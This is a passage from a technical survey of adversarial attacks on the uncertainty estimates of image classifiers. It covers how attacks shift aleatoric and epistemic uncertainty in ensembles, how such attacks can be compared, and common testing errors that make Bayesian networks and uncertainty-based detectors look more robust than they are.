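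| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Brier bound | Approximate ECE bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 / 0.081 | 10.9% / 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 / 0.102 | 27.8% / 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 / 0.194 | 49.3% / 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 / 0.249 | 56.4% / 47.1% |

At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the upper bound on ECE under attack is 41% even for the better network, which is too loose to be of much use. A classifier that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of exactly 0.25, and no attack that preserved its labels could change that score. Ordinary adversarial training can't guarantee a score that low at a radius of 0.5, but the new training can. The calculation also leaves out images whose labels the method can't certify at the given radius, which are the images an attack is most likely to succeed on.

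Neither bound covers the split between AU and EU, since both concern only the confidence in the predicted class. An ensemble's average prediction can stay the same whether its members agree or disagree, so a bound on confidence doesn't stop an attacker from turning one component into the other. But a certified minimum confidence does limit the size of both. With ten classes and a minimum of 0.9, total uncertainty is at most 0.545 nats, so neither AU nor EU can exceed that.

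Median smoothing, which Kopetzki and colleagues applied to Dirichlet networks, could in principle bound AU and EU separately, because it works for any single number calculated from an image. However, the median AU and median EU would not necessarily add up to the median total. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image, a five-member ensemble would also need 5,000 passes per image.

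## Comparing attacks that raise one kind of uncertainty and lower the other

Suppose one attack on an ensemble raises aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and lowers epistemic uncertainty (EU), while another attack does the reverse. Which attack did more damage depends on how the tester combines the two changes. Sometimes the opposite changes simply result from the formulas for AU and EU and reveal little about the attack.

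### Two constraints

In the entropy decomposition, AU and EU add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. If $\Delta$ is the change that a perturbation causes, then

$$\Delta\mathrm{AU} + \Delta\mathrm{EU} = \Delta H(\bar p).$$

If the attack leaves $\bar p$ unchanged, the right side is zero, and any rise in AU comes with an equal fall in EU, because total entropy depends on the second-order distribution only through its average, as Wimmer and colleagues point out. If a paper reports that such an attack raises AU by 0.1 nats and lowers EU by 0.1 nats, the two changes are a single finding.

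The second constraint comes from the maximum entropy for $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{AU} + \mathrm{EU} \le \ln K$$

An attack that makes every member predict the uniform distribution raises AU to $\ln K$ and therefore forces EU to zero. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the problem also affects ordinary images. Suppose an unfamiliar image starts with an AU of 0.6 nats and an EU of 0.8 in a ten-class ensemble. If the attack succeeds completely, AU rises to 2.303 and EU falls to zero. The attacker only wanted to raise uncertainty, but a test that measured only EU would record it as an over-confidence attack.

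AU and EU can rise together when total uncertainty is far below its maximum, $\ln K$. Two members that both predict (0.95, 0.05) have an AU of 0.199 nats and no EU. If a perturbation moves them to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), AU rises to 0.499 and EU to 0.063. A tester should therefore check whether total uncertainty changed and how close it is to $\ln K$ before interpreting opposite movements in AU and EU.

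### Two attacks with the same total

Consider an ensemble with two members and two classes, and two possible results of an attack, in nats:

| | Members' predictions | Average | Total | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |
| Attack A | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Attack B | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.41, 0.59) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0.366 | 0.244 |

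Attack A makes the ensemble members agree, and attack B makes them disagree. Neither attack changes the predicted label, the members' average prediction or the total uncertainty, so accuracy, ECE, entropy, the Brier score and the log loss detect neither attack. Hoarau's epistemic calibration error also fails to detect them if the first class is correct 70% of the time with no attack, under attack A and under attack B.

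Second-order calibration error could detect both attacks. Suppose that among images with this clean prediction, the true probability of the first class has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. The clean ensemble's variance is also 0.04, so its error is 0. Attack A lowers the ensemble's variance to 0, which gives an error of 0.040, and attack B raises it to 0.084, which gives an error of 0.044.

The first constraint holds only for formulas whose total depends on the average alone. Gillis and Trappenberg describe another family of measures, which compare the members with each other instead of with their average. One is the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence. Added to AU, it gives a total called the expected pairwise cross-entropy. Five measures give these results:

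| Measure of EU | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Matching total (clean, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.102 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.611, 0.611, 0.611 |
| Variance summed over classes | 0.080 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.420, 0.420, 0.420 |
| Zero-one | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.300 |
| Upper minus lower entropy | 0.368 | 0 | 0.637 | 0.693, 0.611, 0.693 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.220 | 0 | 0.719 | 0.729, 0.611, 1.086 |

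The zero-one measure does not detect attack A, because neither clean member predicts the second class. With the pairwise measure, attack A lowers the total and attack B raises it, so a threshold on this total could detect both.

However, the pairwise divergence has no upper limit, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single probability near zero can dominate it. Suppose attack B moved the first member's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 and the second's from 0.41 to 0.401, which keeps the average the same. Mutual information would rise by 11%, from 0.244 to 0.270, but the pairwise divergence would rise by 52%, from 0.719 to 1.093. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that only experiments can settle which measure works best for a given ensemble and type of unfamiliar image.

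### Scores that rank the attacks differently

A simple way to compare attacks is to combine the two changes with a weight $w$ for AU:

$$w\,\Delta\mathrm{AU} + (1-w)\,\Delta\mathrm{EU}$$

If the average prediction is unchanged, this equals $(2w-1)\,\Delta\mathrm{AU}$. With equal weights it is zero for every such attack, however large the changes. With any other weights, the ranking depends on which component counts for more:

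| Score | Attack A | Attack B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed changes, equal weights | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Signed changes, 0.7 for AU and 0.3 for EU | +0.041 | −0.057 | A |
| Signed changes, 0.3 for AU and 0.7 for EU | −0.041 | +0.057 | B |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.203 | 0.285 | B |
| Fall in EU | 0.102 | −0.143 | A |
| Share of the possible change in EU | 100% | 83% | A |

The last row shows each attack's change in EU as a share of the largest change possible. When the average prediction of two members is (0.7, 0.3), their EU can range from 0 to 0.274 nats. Attack A removed all the EU, while attack B raised it by 83% of the possible increase.

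Summing the absolute changes in the two kinds of uncertainty prevents a rise in one from cancelling a fall in the other, but it treats opposite failures as equivalent. An attack that lowers epistemic uncertainty can get an unfamiliar image accepted, and one that raises it can get a good prediction rejected. A signed score for a stated goal, such as lowering epistemic uncertainty, is easier to interpret than this sum.

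### Where comparisons go wrong

Ledda and colleagues labelled variance as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the average prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. By these measures, attack A appears to remove all the epistemic uncertainty and leave the aleatoric unchanged, although AU rises by 20%. Attack B appears to more than double the epistemic uncertainty and again leave the aleatoric unchanged, although AU falls by 28%.

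Variance and mutual information can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an over-confidence attack changes two members' predictions from (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) to (0.999, 0.001) and (0.9, 0.1). The variance summed over classes falls from 0.020 to 0.005, but mutual information rises from 0.021 to 0.033 nats. Two papers could therefore report opposite effects on EU for the same perturbed image.

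Dividing AU and EU by their maximum values can make an attack that only converts one into the other appear to change total uncertainty. With ten classes and a five-member ensemble, the maximum is 2.303 nats for AU and 1.609 for EU. If an attack turns 0.5 nats of AU into EU, normalised AU falls by 0.217, normalised EU rises by 0.311, and their sum rises by 0.094. With 100 dropout passes, both maximums are 2.303 nats, so the same exchange leaves the sum unchanged. A comparison of the two methods would then show a difference caused only by the number of ensemble members or dropout passes.

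Averaging over the dataset can hide large changes in EU on individual images. If half the test images respond as they would under attack A and half as they would under attack B, average EU rises by only 0.020 nats, even though EU falls to zero for half the images and more than doubles for the rest.

Averages can also make it look as if an attack turned one kind of uncertainty into the other when no single image had both changes. If AU rises by 0.3 nats on only half the images and EU falls by 0.3 nats on only the other half, average AU rises by 0.15 nats and average EU falls by the same amount. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* compares clean and attacked images on 16 datasets separately for AU and for EU, which doesn't show whether the images that lose one component are the ones that gain the other.

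Measuring only the quantity an attack optimises can miss its other effects. On CIFAR-10, Ledda and colleagues found that the stabilising attack lowered variance further than the minimum-variance attack did. They could see this only because they measured variance under both attacks. Tuna and colleagues found that an attack designed to raise epistemic uncertainty changed predicted labels almost as often as an attack on the label loss, so its effect was not limited to epistemic uncertainty.

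Testing a classifier against too few attacks can be misleading. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tested classifiers with a standard PGD attack and with one that targets entropy, and measured accuracy and log loss under both. The adversarially trained model looked robust to standard attacks but performed worse under the entropy attack, a weakness that testing with PGD alone would not have revealed.

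### Equal conditions

The attacks should use the same norm, pixel scale, perturbation budget and amount of computation. Giving them the same number of steps doesn't ensure equal computation, because one step may use many predictions. The attacks by Ledda and colleagues, for example, used 4,500 predictions per image against dropout networks but ten against DUQ.

Each attack should save the image that does best on the attack's objective, and the tester should measure everything on that image. If the tester reports the lowest EU from one step and the highest AU from another, the two values come from different perturbations.

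For dropout networks, the final measurement should use random dropout masks that the attack did not use. Using the same new masks for the clean and attacked images reduces the sampling noise in the difference between their uncertainty estimates.

A test also needs attacks in both directions on each component, because a network may have little room to move in one of them. To find out whether an attacker can exchange AU for EU without changing the total, the test can include an attack that penalises movement of the average:

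$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \pm\,\mathrm{EU}(x+\delta) + \lambda \,\big\|\bar p(x+\delta) - \bar p(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The plus sign is used to search for results like attack A and the minus sign for results like attack B. The larger $\lambda$ is, the less the average may change. Attacks A and B show that the formulas permit this exchange, but only an experiment can show whether a small perturbation of a real image can produce it.

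### Every attack against every measure

The most informative summary is a table with one row per attack and one column per measure. For two members and two classes, the results of completely successful attacks follow from the formulas:

| Attack | Total | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise AU | 0.693 | **0.693** | 0 |
| Lower AU | 0 or 0.693 | **0** | 0 or 0.693 |
| Raise EU | 0.693 | 0 | **0.693** |
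| Lower EU | 0 to 0.693 | 0 to 0.693 | **0** |
| Raise the total | **0.693** | 0 to 0.693 | 0 to 0.693 |
| Lower the total | **0** | 0 | 0 |

Bold type marks the quantity that the attack optimises. Raising either component to its maximum forces the other to zero, but lowering one does not determine the other. For example, an attack that lowers AU makes each member certain, but the members may be certain of the same class or of different ones. Whether the attack lowers or raises EU depends on the members' initial predictions and on the path that the optimiser takes.

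In a real test, each cell would hold the average change with an error margin, and further columns would show accuracy, error AUROC and OOD AUROC. Each row would show what an attack changed besides its target. Comparing attacks within a column would also show whether each one searched well. If another attack lowers EU further than the attack designed to lower it, the designed attack searched poorly, and the largest reduction in the column is the better estimate of what an attacker can do.

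The table should come with the change in each image's AU and EU, calculated as the value after the attack minus the clean value. A scatter plot of the two changes separates images that lost both kinds of uncertainty from those that gained one and lost the other. Images whose total uncertainty did not change lie on the line $\Delta\mathrm{EU} = -\Delta\mathrm{AU}$. Reporting the share of images in each quadrant keeps opposite changes from cancelling, as they would in an average.

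### Pareto fronts

A Pareto comparison avoids choosing weights. One attack dominates another if it does at least as well on both components, in the directions the attacker wants, and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto front. Here are four invented attacks that try to lower both components:

| Attack | Fall in AU | Fall in EU | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
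| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 | 0.12 | Yes |
| E | 0.08 | 0.10 | No, D does better on both |
| F | 0.15 | 0.10 | Yes |

Ranking the attacks by a weighted sum puts C first if AU's weight is above 0.26 and D first if it is below. F never ranks first, although it lowers AU more than D does and EU more than C does. Of the four attacks, only F succeeds against a system that fails only when AU falls by at least 0.12 and EU by at least 0.08.

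Attack A dominates attack B if the attacker's goal is to raise AU and lower EU, and B dominates A if the goal is the reverse. If the goal is to lower both, neither dominates. This is true of any two attacks that produce the same total uncertainty but split it differently, because the one with lower AU must have higher EU.

### The effect on a decision

Suppose a system rejects images with EU above 0.2 nats. Of the remaining images, it sends those with AU above 0.55 to a second labeller and accepts the prediction for the rest. It accepts the prediction for the clean image, sends the image to a second labeller after attack A, and rejects it after attack B. If a rejection costs more than a second label, attack B did more harm in this case.

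Making the members agree can be worse when the image is unfamiliar. Suppose the clean predictions are those in attack B's row, so the system rejects the image. An attack that moves both members to (0.7, 0.3) removes the disagreement that caused the rejection, and only the second labeller can still catch the problem. If the AU threshold were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the system would accept the image.

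De Jong and colleagues suggest a different rule, which is to ask a person when EU is high, because a person may recognise an object that the model doesn't know, and to take a new picture when AU is high, because nobody can identify an object that isn't visible. Under this rule, an attack that turns EU into AU makes the system photograph a clear but unfamiliar object again, which doesn't help. An attack that turns AU into EU makes the system send a person a picture in which they can't identify the object either. De Jong and colleagues also note that people often have information the model lacks, so a second labeller may still help when the model reports high AU.

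A system that uses only the average prediction or total uncertainty makes the same decision before and after attacks A and B. Hoarau proved that if a model meets his standard of epistemic calibration, the spread of its members' predictions adds no information about the label to what the average gives. For such a model, the split between AU and EU can't help predict whether an answer is right, though it may still indicate what to do about an uncertain one. Real networks may not meet the standard, especially on attacked images, so a test should report how many decisions changed and how much harm those changes did.

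### Can AU and EU be separated?

An attack can be said to target only one kind of uncertainty if the two estimates measure different things. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) reports that learning one kind of uncertainty affected the other, and that aleatoric uncertainty was unreliable on images unlike the training data. Ensembles separated the two best overall.

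Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured how similarly the AU and EU estimates rank images in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks. The rank correlation between AU and EU, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

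Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network has less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas. As evidence that better separation is possible, they paired the entropy of an ordinary network with a distance-based score and found a correlation of 0.15. However, they had tuned the distance-based score on the corruptions they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared on slightly stronger ones. The pair is therefore weaker evidence for a general measure of EU than the low correlation suggests.

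*Position* (2025), by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, cites findings that AU and EU estimates can also be used interchangeably. The two did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images, and about equally well at predicting disagreement among human labellers.

De Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone doesn't show that separation failed. If the true AU and EU of the images are correlated, accurate estimates must be correlated too. They therefore tried to change one kind of uncertainty at a time, by training on 1% to 100% of the data to vary EU and by shuffling 0% to 100% of the labels to vary AU. A good AU estimate should not respond to the amount of data, and a good EU estimate should not respond to label noise. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the loss of accuracy in the experiment where it should stay constant, so the ideal is zero:

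| Deep ensemble | AU, as training data shrink | EU, as label noise grows |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.947 (size only) | 0.015 (size only) |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | −0.902 | 0.312 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned from shared ImageNet weights | 0.904 | 0.985 |

On ImageNet, epistemic uncertainty (EU) passed the test and aleatoric uncertainty (AU) failed it. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble trained from scratch had lower AU when it had less data, so AU and EU moved in opposite directions even without an attack. Wimmer and colleagues found instead that AU on CIFAR-10 was highest with the least data. The results may differ because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on the smaller datasets to avoid underfitting.

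These correlations measure how steady a trend is, not how large it is. The CIFAR-10 experiment has only seven training-set sizes, and an AU estimate that changed by a tiny amount from one size to the next could still have a correlation close to 1. Their summary score has the same weakness because it averages four errors based on correlations like these. They name deep ensembles the best method, but in their main comparison Monte Carlo dropout has a lower error on CIFAR-10 (0.295 versus 0.415), and Flipout, a Bayesian method, has a lower average error over four datasets (0.363 versus 0.434).

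### What this means for attacks on one component

A high correlation between AU and EU on clean images doesn't prevent an attacker from raising one and lowering the other. The correlation describes how the estimates vary from image to image, whereas an attack changes a single image in a direction chosen for its effect on those estimates. Part of the correlation also follows from the formulas. Neither component can exceed the total uncertainty, so both must be close to zero on the many CIFAR-10 images that a good ensemble classifies with near certainty.

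A correlation between AU and EU makes it harder to interpret an attack that moves both in the same direction. If images with high AU usually have high EU, a perturbation that makes a digit look ambiguous may raise EU without targeting it. One control compares each attacked image with clean images that have about the same total uncertainty. In the two-member example, EU is 17% of the total before the attack, 0% after attack A and 40% after attack B. If clean images with a total near 0.611 nats usually have an EU share of 10–25%, both attacks moved the share outside its usual range. If an attack raised the total but left the share within that range, there would be little reason to say that it targeted EU. Random noise with the same budget is a second control, because it shows how the share changes when the perturbation is not optimised.

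Even an unusual change in the split between AU and EU depends on the model. Wimmer and colleagues also tested their two rectangle classifiers, an ensemble and a Laplace approximation, on shapes increasingly close to squares. The ensemble mostly gave higher AU, as expected for ambiguous shapes, but with the Laplace approximation most of the uncertainty was EU and AU barely changed. An attack that made rectangles look squarer could therefore count as an attack on AU for the ensemble and on EU for the Laplace approximation.

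When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights, the ensemble had far less epistemic uncertainty (EU) than ensembles trained from scratch. An over-confidence attack on a fine-tuned ensemble like this can remove only a little EU, so a small fall would not show that the ensemble is robust.

None of these separation studies used adversarial perturbations, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good average separation doesn't guarantee good separation on individual images. For now, an attacker can show that a perturbation raised mutual information while average member entropy stayed level. To show that the perturbation changed only the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty, the attacker would also need evidence that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty on the attacked images.

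## Testing errors that make uncertainty look robust

A successful attack proves that the damage is possible, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Most mistakes in a test weaken the attack, so they make a classifier's uncertainty estimates look more robust than they are.

### Attacks that ignore the uncertainty estimate

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie away from the natural images a network has learned. Their detector therefore measures the density of training images around an image in feature space, which should be low for an adversarial image, and the variance across 50 dropout passes, which should be high. On MNIST, a simple model combining the two measures distinguished attacked digits from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 92.6%. The CIFAR-10 detector that Ledda and colleagues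 describe, which had a 96% detection rate, used only the variance. All the attacks that Feinman and colleagues describe are designed only to change the label, not to keep the variance low.

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated this dropout detector and nine others in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Their adaptive attack evaded it 98% of the time on CIFAR-10. The attack needed large perturbations, so the detector did make the attacker's task harder, but the 96% detection rate doesn't measure how much harder.

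Carlini and Wagner recommend testing against three attackers. The first doesn't know about the detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows the method but not the trained parameters. Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their designers believed, even against the first attacker, because the tests used a stronger label attack.

The second attacker needs a loss that covers both the label and the detector, and the most obvious choice often makes a defence look far stronger than it is. One of the ten detectors was a separate network that scored each image as natural or adversarial. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, scaled its score to match the other ten, and ran their usual attack on the combination. It succeeded on every MNIST digit, with an average $\ell_2$ change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected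 network. A test of an uncertainty-based detector should likewise report the success rate of an attack that includes the uncertainty in its loss, and the extra perturbation that attack needs.

### Coding errors in tests of Bayesian networks

Several papers reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks without any special defence. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues checked the public code behind four of these papers and found errors in all four. After they corrected the errors, the evidence of robustness disappeared.

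All four applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack software takes raw scores as input and converts them to probabilities, but a Bayesian network already outputs averaged probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.09, so the loss can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46. If the true class has a probability of 0.01 and a wrong class has 0.99, the gradient with respect to the true class's score is 0.011 instead of 0.99. A gradient that small is more likely to be lost to rounding. Taking the logarithm of the averaged probability directly avoids the problem.

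Smith and Gal's code for photographs of cats and dogs had two more errors. It left batch normalisation in training mode, which rescales a network's features using statistics of the current batch instead of fixed values. Because the code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, these statistics could reveal which group an image came from. The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ranged from 0 to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty (EU). Since the detector was supposed to accept noisy images, the error made its scores look better.

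With these errors fixed, rejecting the most uncertain images removed at least as many clean images as adversarial ones, and EU did no better than total uncertainty. Smith and Gal's score of 0.73 for mutual information is therefore not good evidence that mutual information detects attacks. Feng and colleagues used a different metric, so they don't give a corrected version of that score.

The other three papers concern the accuracy of the predicted labels. Two of them, by Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022), used variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but more exact way to sample a network's weights. The third, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), added a penalty during training that was meant to make the network robust. The table gives accuracy on MNIST under attack:

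| Network | Attack | With the errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |
| With Zhang and colleagues' penalty, budget 0.16 | FGSM | 44.2% | 24.0% |
| With Zhang and colleagues' penalty, budget 0.16 | PGD, 15 steps | 11.4% | 4.2% |

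In the original HMC and variational results, 40 steps of PGD did slightly less damage than a single FGSM step. This was a warning sign, because PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget.

Zhang and colleagues' code calculated each gradient on one randomly sampled network. It also used a PGD step size of 100,000 with a perturbation budget of only 0.16. The first step therefore moved every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, and later steps could only leave it there or flip it to the opposite edge.

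A simple check for such errors is to run the same attack code on an undefended network. If PGD doesn't bring the network's accuracy close to zero at the usual perturbation budget, the attack is probably broken.

### Bayesian networks under a corrected attack

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests of HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of variational inference. They used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Under 40 steps of PGD, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell to about 0.6% on MNIST and 5–7% on FashionMNIST, and that of a ResNet-18 fell to 4–5% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks did about as badly, and there was no significant difference at smaller budgets either.

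They also mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy of the rest over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used PGD+, which spends 40 steps on the label and then 40 on lowering total uncertainty. In a separate test, they mixed familiar images with out-of-distribution (OOD) images and used PGD to lower the uncertainty of the OOD images. Each cell below gives the average accuracy in percent:

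| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | OOD, no attack | OOD, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, other three | 75.0–88.5 | 24.6–38.8 | 17.5–27.3 | 83.9–84.1 | 15.5–20.0 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST, other three | 62.0–75.3 | 30.7–31.9 | 24.2–28.9 | 75.3–77.1 | 15.2–21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, all but HMC | 77.0–85.2 | 19.8–22.9 | 19.7–20.1 | 77.5–80.5 | 15.2–15.3 |

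If half the test images are clean and labelled correctly, and the other half are attacked or OOD and labelled wrongly, random rejection scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give 12.5% as the worst possible score and 87.5% as the best, but these limits hold only if accuracy changes linearly with the share of images rejected. In the worst case, the system rejects all the correctly labelled images first. After it has rejected a share $r$ of all the images, its accuracy on the rest is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$. This reaches zero at $r = 0.5$, and the average over all rejection rates is 15.3%. The best possible average is 84.7%. The attacked OOD images on CIFAR-10 therefore produced practically the worst score possible, so the networks were more certain about nearly all the attacked house numbers than about the photographs.

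A test with FGSM alone would have suggested that the uncertainty estimates can help detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detection scores under FGSM were 77–85%, above the chance level of 60–69%, which reflects the many labels FGSM left correct. PGD pushed the scores far below chance even though it targeted only the label.

Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed to detect attacked images. That is too strong for HMC on MNIST, which still scored above chance (60.2%) under PGD+. However, the HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, because HMC is too slow for large networks, and a stronger attack might lower its score further. Dropout on MNIST scored slightly higher under PGD+ (27.3%) than under PGD (24.6%), so the longer attack didn't always find the worse image. The tests used only total uncertainty and didn't include CIFAR-100.

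### Randomness and vanishing gradients

When a network's predictions are random or come from several ensemble members, the attack should use the loss of the average prediction. Carbone and colleagues' code instead averaged the gradients of the individual losses. Suppose one member gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The gradient of each member's own loss with respect to its true-class score is 0.1 in size for the first member and 0.99 for the second. When these are averaged, about 91% of the result comes from the member that is already wrong. The gradient of the average prediction's loss also weights each member by its probability for the true label, so about 90% of it comes from the member that is still right.

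Averaged gradients can still be enough to expose a weak defence. Liu and colleagues proposed an adversarially trained Bayesian network in 2018. According to Feng and colleagues, Zimmermann showed in 2019 that the network's robustness fell significantly under an attack that used averaged gradients.

The gradient can also vanish because the network is too confident. If one class's score is 150 higher than all the others, the other classes' probabilities are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Carbone and colleagues' networks had this problem on a large share of images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 during the attack, which reduces a gap of 150 to 1.5 and restores the gradient. They then measured accuracy on the original network, so the rescaling couldn't make the network look weaker.

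An attack can also use too few random samples or too few steps. Feng and colleagues used ten samples per step and found no need for more, whereas Ledda and colleagues used 30. The right number depends on the network, so a tester should increase the samples and steps until the results stop changing.

Running the same attack for more steps can't reveal a weakness that its loss or gradients miss, so results that have stopped changing can still be far from the worst case. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the IKL-AT networks' accuracy under attack by only about 0.2 percentage points, but switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another four points.

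Convergence is even less informative when an architecture hides its gradients, because an attack with no usable gradient also stops making progress. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, the losses of all the attacked images converged within 150 steps, but this doesn't rule out a failed attack on Kang2021Stable, the network based on differential equations. The paper marks this network's small uncertainty span of 0.149 nats as unreliable. The under-confidence attack left its signed ECE at −0.01, while every other network's signed ECE rose by at least 0.05.

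The paper also suggests testing with perturbations transferred from another network. Images crafted on one of the other 14 networks to cause over-confidence or under-confidence would show whether Kang2021Stable's entropy is really hard to change. A tester can also increase the perturbation budget until the attacker could replace the whole image. If the entropy still barely changes, the attack is faulty.

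### Which image the attack saves

An attack that takes repeated gradient steps produces many images, and the result of an uncertainty test can depend on which one it saves. Feinman and colleagues point out that such an attack can stop as soon as the label changes or continue past the decision boundary. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the setting $\kappa$ controls this by fixing how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the next highest. With two classes, $\kappa = 0$ allows a prediction of one half each, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. With $\kappa = 5$, the wrong class has a probability of at least 0.993, and the entropy is at most 0.040 nats. A detector based on entropy could therefore catch nearly all the images made with $\kappa = 0$ and none of those made with $\kappa = 5$.

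Uncertainty estimates can also look more robust than they are if an attack returns the clean image whenever it fails to change the label. Suppose a classifier labels a clean image correctly with a confidence of 0.8, and an attack lowers the confidence to 0.45 without changing the label. The attack has made a correct answer look doubtful, but if it returns the clean image, the results omit this drop in confidence.

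This probably explains a strange result in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. The table compares accuracy, AUGRC and error AUROC under two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks, which use the larger architecture and basic augmentation.

| Method | Accuracy, PGD-100 | AUGRC, PGD-100 | AUROC, PGD-100 | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 54.4% | 0.159 | 0.777 | 0.975 |
| AT-AWP | 57.8% | 0.147 | 0.765 | 0.966 |
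| TRADES | 55.9% | 0.152 | 0.777 | 0.930 |
| TRADES-AWP | 59.1% | 0.137 | 0.782 | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 59.4% | 0.136 | 0.777 | 0.932 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 53.9% | 0.165 | 0.766 | 0.932 |
| EV-AT | 58.7% | 0.136 | 0.791 | 0.970 |

AutoAttack is a stronger label attack than 100-step PGD, lowering the accuracy of standard adversarial training (AT) to 51.6% rather than 54.4%. Yet AUGRC, where lower is better, improves from 0.159 under PGD to 0.123 under AutoAttack. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so AUROC must have risen enough to outweigh the extra errors. It rises from 0.777 to 0.975, above the 0.868 measured on clean images. The stronger attack therefore seems to have made the uncertainty estimates better than they were with no attack.

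This is probably because AutoAttack returns the clean image when it can't change the label, and often saves successful perturbations close to the decision boundary. Correct predictions would then keep their original confidence, while many incorrect ones would have high uncertainty. PGD perturbs even the images that stay correctly classified, and it keeps pushing the misclassified ones towards higher confidence.

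The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, but its other results fit it. The version of EV-AT without alignment classified 39% of clean images correctly, with an AUROC of 0.675. Under AutoAttack it classified only 1% correctly, but its AUROC rose to 0.906. An attack that makes nearly every prediction wrong seems unlikely to improve the uncertainty estimates so much unless the saved images are responsible.

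The difference also affects which methods look best. AT's advantage over TRADES in ranking errors becomes a tie under PGD-100. EV-AT leads IKL-AT in AUGRC under AutoAttack, at 0.107 compared with 0.113. Under PGD-100, that lead disappears with basic augmentation, but with Cutout EV-AT still leads, at 0.128 compared with 0.141. With three existing methods, a system could accept 18–26% of images at 5% risk, but these figures were measured under AutoAttack and are probably too high as well.

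To avoid this problem, a test of selective classification should save the image with the lowest confidence when the label is right and the one with the highest confidence when the label is wrong. Reporting how many images the attack returned unchanged would show whether the problem occurred.

### Thresholds chosen on attacked images

A detector's designer may use attacked images to train the detector or set its threshold. Feinman and colleagues criticised this because an attacker could use other attacks, and Carlini and Wagner's results support the criticism. Two detectors trained on images from FGSM and another early attack caught such images almost perfectly on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the detectors with their own attack, the detectors still caught 98% of new attacked digits, but on CIFAR-10 they caught 70% of attacked images while wrongly rejecting 40% of clean ones. An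 attack designed to evade the detectors succeeded on every MNIST digit.

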